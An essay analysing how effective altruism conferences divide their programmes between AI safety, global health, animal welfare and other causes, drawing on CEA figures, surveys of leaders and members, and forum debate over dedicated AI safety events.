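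A student who wrote up EAGxNordics had a similar experience. Many people there talked about AI safety, including a large group of students who hoped to work on it, and several attendees wanted more about global development and animal welfare. But the talks the student picked out included one from the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, and one from Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people found charities. The programme clearly included other causes, so some of the imbalance was in what people chose to discuss between sessions.

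A second attendee, who contributed to the write-up, found that some of the early-career AI enthusiasts they met couldn't say much about how AI might lead to an existential catastrophe and didn't know the main criticisms of the argument. The attendee feared "an echo chamber of unexamined AI panic", but admitted that this was based on only a few conversations. If the fear is justified, it's a reason to change the AI sessions at least as much as to cut them. A debate about how dangerous AI is would help these enthusiasts more than replacing an AI talk with one on malaria.

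The complaint about Cambridge came from someone who works in global health and had read the organisers' report. They found the tiny amount of global health content "a bit heartbreaking" and guessed that more than a sixteenth of attendees leaned towards global health. The actual share was about a tenth, less than half the share that leaned towards AI.

### Should newcomers see more variety?

The Cambridge team leader largely agreed with this reader. He had wanted a wide range of causes because he thinks of EA as a research question and didn't want attendees to treat it as a body of knowledge to absorb. He thought the team had failed at this because of the staffing problems and late invitations described earlier. The reader was relieved that the imbalance was unintentional.

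The team leader also thought that an EAGx should show more variety than an EA Global, because its attendees have less experience. But for beginners, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Moderation and Content* recommends introductory material that gives somewhat more space to causes that are hard to explain, such as AI, than to easy ones, such as bednets against malaria. It says conferences can be more varied, because most attendees already know the basics and can skip sessions that don't interest them.

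The two sides disagree about whether newcomers are more likely to dismiss AI risk because nobody has explained it properly, or to conclude from the timetable that the movement has already settled on AI. CEA also worries about the second mistake. It warns that if 80% of the content were about one area, people could reasonably take this as a sign that they were supposed to choose it, however carefully the organisers framed it. For an EAGx, the Cambridge view seems stronger, because two or three good sessions can explain the case for working on AI, and further AI talks mostly help people who already accept it.

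According to CEA's published figures for its 2022 EA Global and EAGx conferences combined, 54% of the content was about questions that cut across causes, such as policy, rationality and how to choose a cause. Of the rest, roughly 50% was about existential risks, 20% about animals, 20% about global development and 10% about other causes. Existential risks, including AI, therefore made up about 23% of all content, and global development about 9%.

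### Following the experts

In the 2022 forum exchange that produced the 3:1 estimate, Max Dalton, who ran CEA from 2019 to early 2023, made the main argument for giving AI safety a large share. He wrote that when CEA has to divide up content, it should "represent the range of expert views on cause prioritization". His best guess was that 70–80% of those views favoured work on existential risks or the long-run future. A later commenter quoted this as a sign that there would be much more AI content than they had expected.

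Dalton has since withdrawn the figure, marking the original comment as one he no longer endorsed. After more research and conversations, he wrote that 60% was closer. Both numbers cover much more than AI, so neither is a target for AI alone.

He used experts because comparing causes is hard. Most of CEA's staff hadn't studied all the arguments in depth, so he trusted their best guess less than a survey of people who had. He had tried a couple of times, without success, to commission a survey of everyone who had spent more than a year thinking openly about which causes matter most.

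The main objection is that these experts aren't a neutral sample. People count as experts on choosing causes if they found the question difficult and spent years on it, and such people tend to end up with less obvious answers. Someone who heard about EA in 2013, decided that global poverty was obviously important and then founded a company or a charity wouldn't count. Most of the paid jobs in this research were also at institutes with a longtermist outlook. Another commenter added that people who disagree with the movement's apparent answer tend to leave instead of arguing, which makes the remaining experts look more unanimous every year.

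Dalton accepted that the method would have selection effects and called it a minefield. In *CEA's approach to moderation and content curation* (2023), he added that CEA's staff often favour longtermism and work on existential risk, so people should expect some bias in that direction even when CEA asks for outside views.

The nearest thing to the survey he wanted is *Key EA decision-makers on the future of EA* (2023), which reports the answers of 41 people invited to a meeting of the movement's leaders. On average, they wanted 47% of EA's resources to go to reducing existential risk from AI. They filled in the survey quickly, and the write-up includes a warning against treating them as experts on the subject. When asked how far their organisations' priorities ended up deferring to Open Philanthropy, a major funder of EA work, they gave an average of 4.4 on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7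 (totally). Their answers may therefore not be very independent, which would make them weaker evidence than 41 separate judgements.

### Following the attendees

Organisers could instead match the programme to what attendees care about. A global health worker asked about this before applying to EA Global in Boston, and quoted the organisers' answer in the comments on *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*. The organisers estimated that about 10% of attendees would focus on global health and development, and aimed to devote about 15% of the content to it.

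So the Boston team planned to give global health a larger share of the programme than its share of the audience. Matching the two exactly would have cut global health's part of the programme by a third. The answer satisfied the global health worker, who thought it meant 100 to 150 relevant people and would have had doubts about going if there had been half as many. This is only one person's view, but it supports the New York organisers' guess that people outside AI check what a conference has for them before applying.

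Matching also depends on whose interests count. A reply to the forum post *Is EA half AI* cites a 2024 survey in which 31% of people in EA named AI risk as their top priority and 29% named global health and poverty. The gap between the two was much wider among leaders. The two conference rows in the table below leave out sessions that weren't about a particular cause.

| | AI | All existential risks, including AI | Global health and poverty | Animals |
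| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaders' preferred use of EA resources, 2023 | 47% | 65% | 14% | 12% |
| Top priority of people in EA, 2024 | 31% | Not given | 29% | Not given |
| EA Global and EAGx content, 2022 | Not given | About 50% | About 20% | About 20% |
| EAGxCambridge sessions, 2023 | 33% | 70% | 15% | 15% |

Cambridge gave AI about as much space as the members' priorities would suggest, and less than the leaders' would. Global health got about half the space it would have had under the members' priorities. Other existential risks, including biosecurity, had 37% of these sessions, although the leaders wanted only about 19% of resources to go to them. The global health reader had a reasonable complaint, but AI wasn't the most obvious cause to cut to make room for more global health sessions.

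Meta-EA was another possible place to cut, since it had more sessions than any other topic. One commenter on the Nordics write-up thought that earlier EAGx events had spent too much time on the EA community itself, because far more people have opinions about the community than have expertise in a particular problem.

A cause's share of money or support also doesn't translate directly into a share of the conference programme. A commenter in the 2022 exchange pointed out that GiveWell, which evaluates charities, has already spent years finding good ways to help poor people, so donors can do a lot just by sending money. They don't need a weekend of talks to do that. AI safety depends more on finding researchers and policy staff, which conferences are good for. This is a decent argument for giving AI safety extra time, although people who want to found a health charity also need colleagues and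 advice.

### Giving AI its own conferences

In 2025, one of the organisers of the Zurich AI Safety Day proposed holding more conferences dedicated to AI safety. The organiser argued that local EA groups were talking about AI more and more, which left less room for people with other interests. Meanwhile, people who cared about AI had to find an EA event to meet others in the field, and some of them didn't want to identify with EA. A separate conference would be easier to find, could attract local researchers and politicians, and would help the field develop its own identity. The EA label may also keep some people from realising that an event covers AI safety. A commenter on *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* met someone at EA Global London in 2023 who had completed an AI safety fellowship but hadn't known that EA Global covered the subject until somebody suggested going.

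The proposal was for extra conferences alongside EA Global and EAGx. In 2023, a working group of eight senior people from CEA, Open Philanthropy and other organisations had considered a more drastic change. All eight agreed that CEA should try turning one of its three annual conferences into one about AI or existential risk, but only three wanted all of CEA's conferences to be about specific causes.

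The larger survey of leaders that summer had a similar result. Respondents rated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), the statement that if there were still three EA Global-style conferences a year, conferences on particular causes should replace all of them. The 40 answers averaged 3.13, which is mild opposition, but they varied a lot. The same people mostly agreed that AI safety should include many more people who aren't into EA (5.7) and that most EA outreach should still discuss AI safety (5.6). The conference question was about EA Global, and nobody seems to have asked them the equivalent question about EAGx.

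In February 2024, CEA devoted its Bay Area EA Global to global catastrophic risks, meaning disasters that could do terrible damage worldwide. frances_lorenz, Burduk and Isobel P (2024), in *Review of EA Global Bay Area 2024 (Global Catastrophic Risks)*, reported 820 attendees. The feedback included a complaint that the event focused too much on AI compared with other catastrophic risks. With global health and animals off the programme, people thought AI was crowding out biosecurity and nuclear war. A commenter suggested holding an AI safety event without the EA name, which might attract many more people.

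One such event, the Zurich AI Safety Day, drew more than 200 people on a Saturday in September 2025 for 14 talks and workshops and a fair with over 20 organisations. Survey respondents rated it 4.63 out of 5 and reported about five new meaningful connections each, compared with about eight over a weekend at Berkeley. Eighty per cent said they had decided on concrete next steps, similar to the share at Cambridge who planned to take some action. These comparisons are loose because only about a third of attendees answered the survey and the questions weren't identical. Still, the event seems to have done about as well as an EAGx, even though its mostly volunteer team had little conference experience and one month to prepare after funding was confirmed.

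The Zurich event is a good test of whether an AI safety conference can work. It provides little evidence on whether such conferences help other causes, because that depends on EAGx teams reducing their AI content in response, and there is no sign that any team did.

### What newcomers and specialists would lose

A newcomer at an AI-only conference can learn the subject faster, but may never hear the case for other causes. Someone better suited to biosecurity or animal welfare could spend years in AI safety because it was the first cause they came across. A general conference also introduces people to ideas they wouldn't have looked for. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at EA Global in New York in October 2026, told AFP (in a report published by eNCA) that he had at first found the movement's interest in AI "a little bit off-putting". He now thinks he was "totally wrong". He might not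 have chosen a conference on AI safety when he was still sceptical.

AI specialists have more to gain from separate events. The Zurich team aimed for 60% of attendees to have experience in the field, which would spare researchers some of the many student requests they got at Berkeley. They would mainly lose contact with people who might question their assumptions or bring in useful knowledge. One commenter, writing about what advanced AI could mean for animals, argued that AI safety pays too little attention to other species and that people in animal welfare could help correct this. Those conversations are much less likely if the two groups go to different conferences.

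For global health specialists, an EAGx with less AI would probably be more useful, provided enough people still came. If it stays heavy on AI, they can easily go elsewhere. Another commenter put EA's spending on global health and development at $400 million in 2021, while the world spent nearly $70 billion on development assistance for health alone. The commenter had met global health people at EA Globals who were no longer sure the conferences were for them. If they stop coming, the next audience will lean further towards AI.

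Some people in AI safety may be leaving as well. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay reposted on the EA Forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now just say they work on AI safety. If they also stop attending EAGx conferences, organisers could have trouble finding AI speakers, as the New York team did in 2023.

### CEA's position in 2026

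Zachary Robinson, Dalton's successor at CEA, has tried to keep AI prominent without letting it define the movement. In his opening speech at EA Global London in 2024, he said CEA would put EA's principles first, but that he expected AI to remain its biggest focus. One attendee reported that many people there found the two statements hard to reconcile. In November 2026, he told AFP that AI safety gets the most emphasis, but that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety".

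The two parts of his position are compatible, because CEA can teach people how to compare causes and also believe that the comparison currently favours AI. But attendees see the result of CEA's comparison on the timetable before they can make their own. His statement gives local teams very little guidance, since AI could get the most emphasis with a quarter of the sessions or with three quarters. The 2022 figures are still the clearest split CEA has published for its conferences, and Dalton said when he publicised them that his successors might do things differently.
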